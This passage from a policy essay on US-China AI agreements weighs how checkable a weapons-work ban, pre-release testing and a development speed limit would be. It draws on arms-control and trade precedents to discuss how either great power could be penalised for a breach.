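Ranking the agreements by how easy they would be to check gives a different order. A ban on weapons work is easy to sign because neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, but a small group could break it unseen by inspectors, using a model it already has. Tests before release would give inspectors a known model to examine at a known time, but would miss a model that its owner never released. A speed limit would need the widest access, because improvements come partly from algorithms, though inspectors could monitor the chips that run the experiments, which fill large data centres.

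For a ban on Amodei's list that both governments want anyway, the management that Chayes and Chayes recommend is probably enough, with clear definitions and help for states that cannot police their own laboratories. A speed limit would be what Downs and colleagues call a deep agreement, since a government that secretly broke it might gain a lasting lead. It would need much better monitoring and the threat of much heavier penalties.

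Testing before release seems the best place to start monitoring, even though it is second on Amodei's list. The two governments could begin with models already on sale, where there is less to hide, and learn whether each other's inspectors and machines are reliable. They would learn little of this from a ban on weapons work, because they would rarely have anything to inspect.

### Who could penalise a great power?

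The United Nations Security Council could not punish a breach by either country, because both have a veto, so in practice the injured side would have to respond itself. If one person in a village of 50 steals, the other 49 can fine him together, but in an agreement between two states the only other member is the victim, which must also act as judge.

Consultation is the mildest response, and it has worked when a later benefit depended on the result. The United States complained about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk from 1983 onwards but stayed in the ABM Treaty. It said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had dealt with the radar. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. The six-year delay was tolerable because the radar never came into service.

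A similar approach failed with the intermediate-range missile treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. It raised the matter repeatedly and in 2017 put trade restrictions on two Russian companies. Russia denied the accusation and deployed the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Russia seems to have wanted this missile more than the Soviet Union had wanted its radar, and two companies' losses were unlikely to change that.

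Suspending a benefit is closer to an Ostrom-style fine, but a state must first be providing that benefit. The United States could use access to advanced chips. It tightened its controls on sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, so it currently has little to withdraw. Baker and colleagues suggested that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace sweeping bans. Suppose the United States licensed 200,000 chips a quarter for Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors. If China filed a declaration late, the United States could hold back 5 percent of the next shipment until the declaration arrived. It could hold back 25 percent for a second lapse and stop shipments altogether if China refused entry to inspectors.

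China would also need something to withhold, or only China would face a penalty. Its 2025 restrictions on rare-earth metal exports alarmed American manufacturers, so it could make part of that supply depend on American compliance. Both governments might struggle to keep such penalties separate from their other trade disputes. A 5 percent cut in chips would deter little if China expected the next round of tariff talks to reverse it.

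Trade law shows that a modest penalty can change a great power's behavior. In 2003, after the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks. The United States had agreed to accept the WTO's rulings, and the judges did not work for its opponent. But a great power can tolerate small penalties for years and still disable the system that imposes them. Since 2017, the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can now stall it by appealing.

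Reciprocal withdrawal, in which one side stops doing what the other has stopped doing, needs no judge. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, including inspections and exchanges of data. The United States responded by withholding its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but it kept to the treaty's limits on warheads and said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned. Russia had not returned when the treaty expired in February 2026, though it too had said it would keep to the limits until then.

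The same distinction would matter for AI. If China stopped admitting American inspectors, the United States could send Chinese inspectors home and lose only some of the reassurance it had been giving China. If it abandoned safety tests because China had, it would add its own dangerous models to China's. Both governments should also keep the incident channel open during a dispute, since that is when they are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

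A panel of other countries could decide whether a breach had occurred, as the committee of ten does under the Montreal Protocol. Neither the United States nor China would obey it automatically, but a finding by countries with no stake in the race would be harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation, and it would help other governments decide whether to join in a penalty. Some of them have influence of their own, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, which supply machines and chips that developers in both countries want.

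As with companies, a modest first penalty suits a late declaration or a disputed reading of the rules, but not a secret project that could do permanent damage. States could therefore agree in advance that some breaches, such as a hidden data centre or a refusal to admit inspectors, lead straight to the heaviest response. They could also give a government a few days to explain itself first, in case a company had hidden the data centre from it too.
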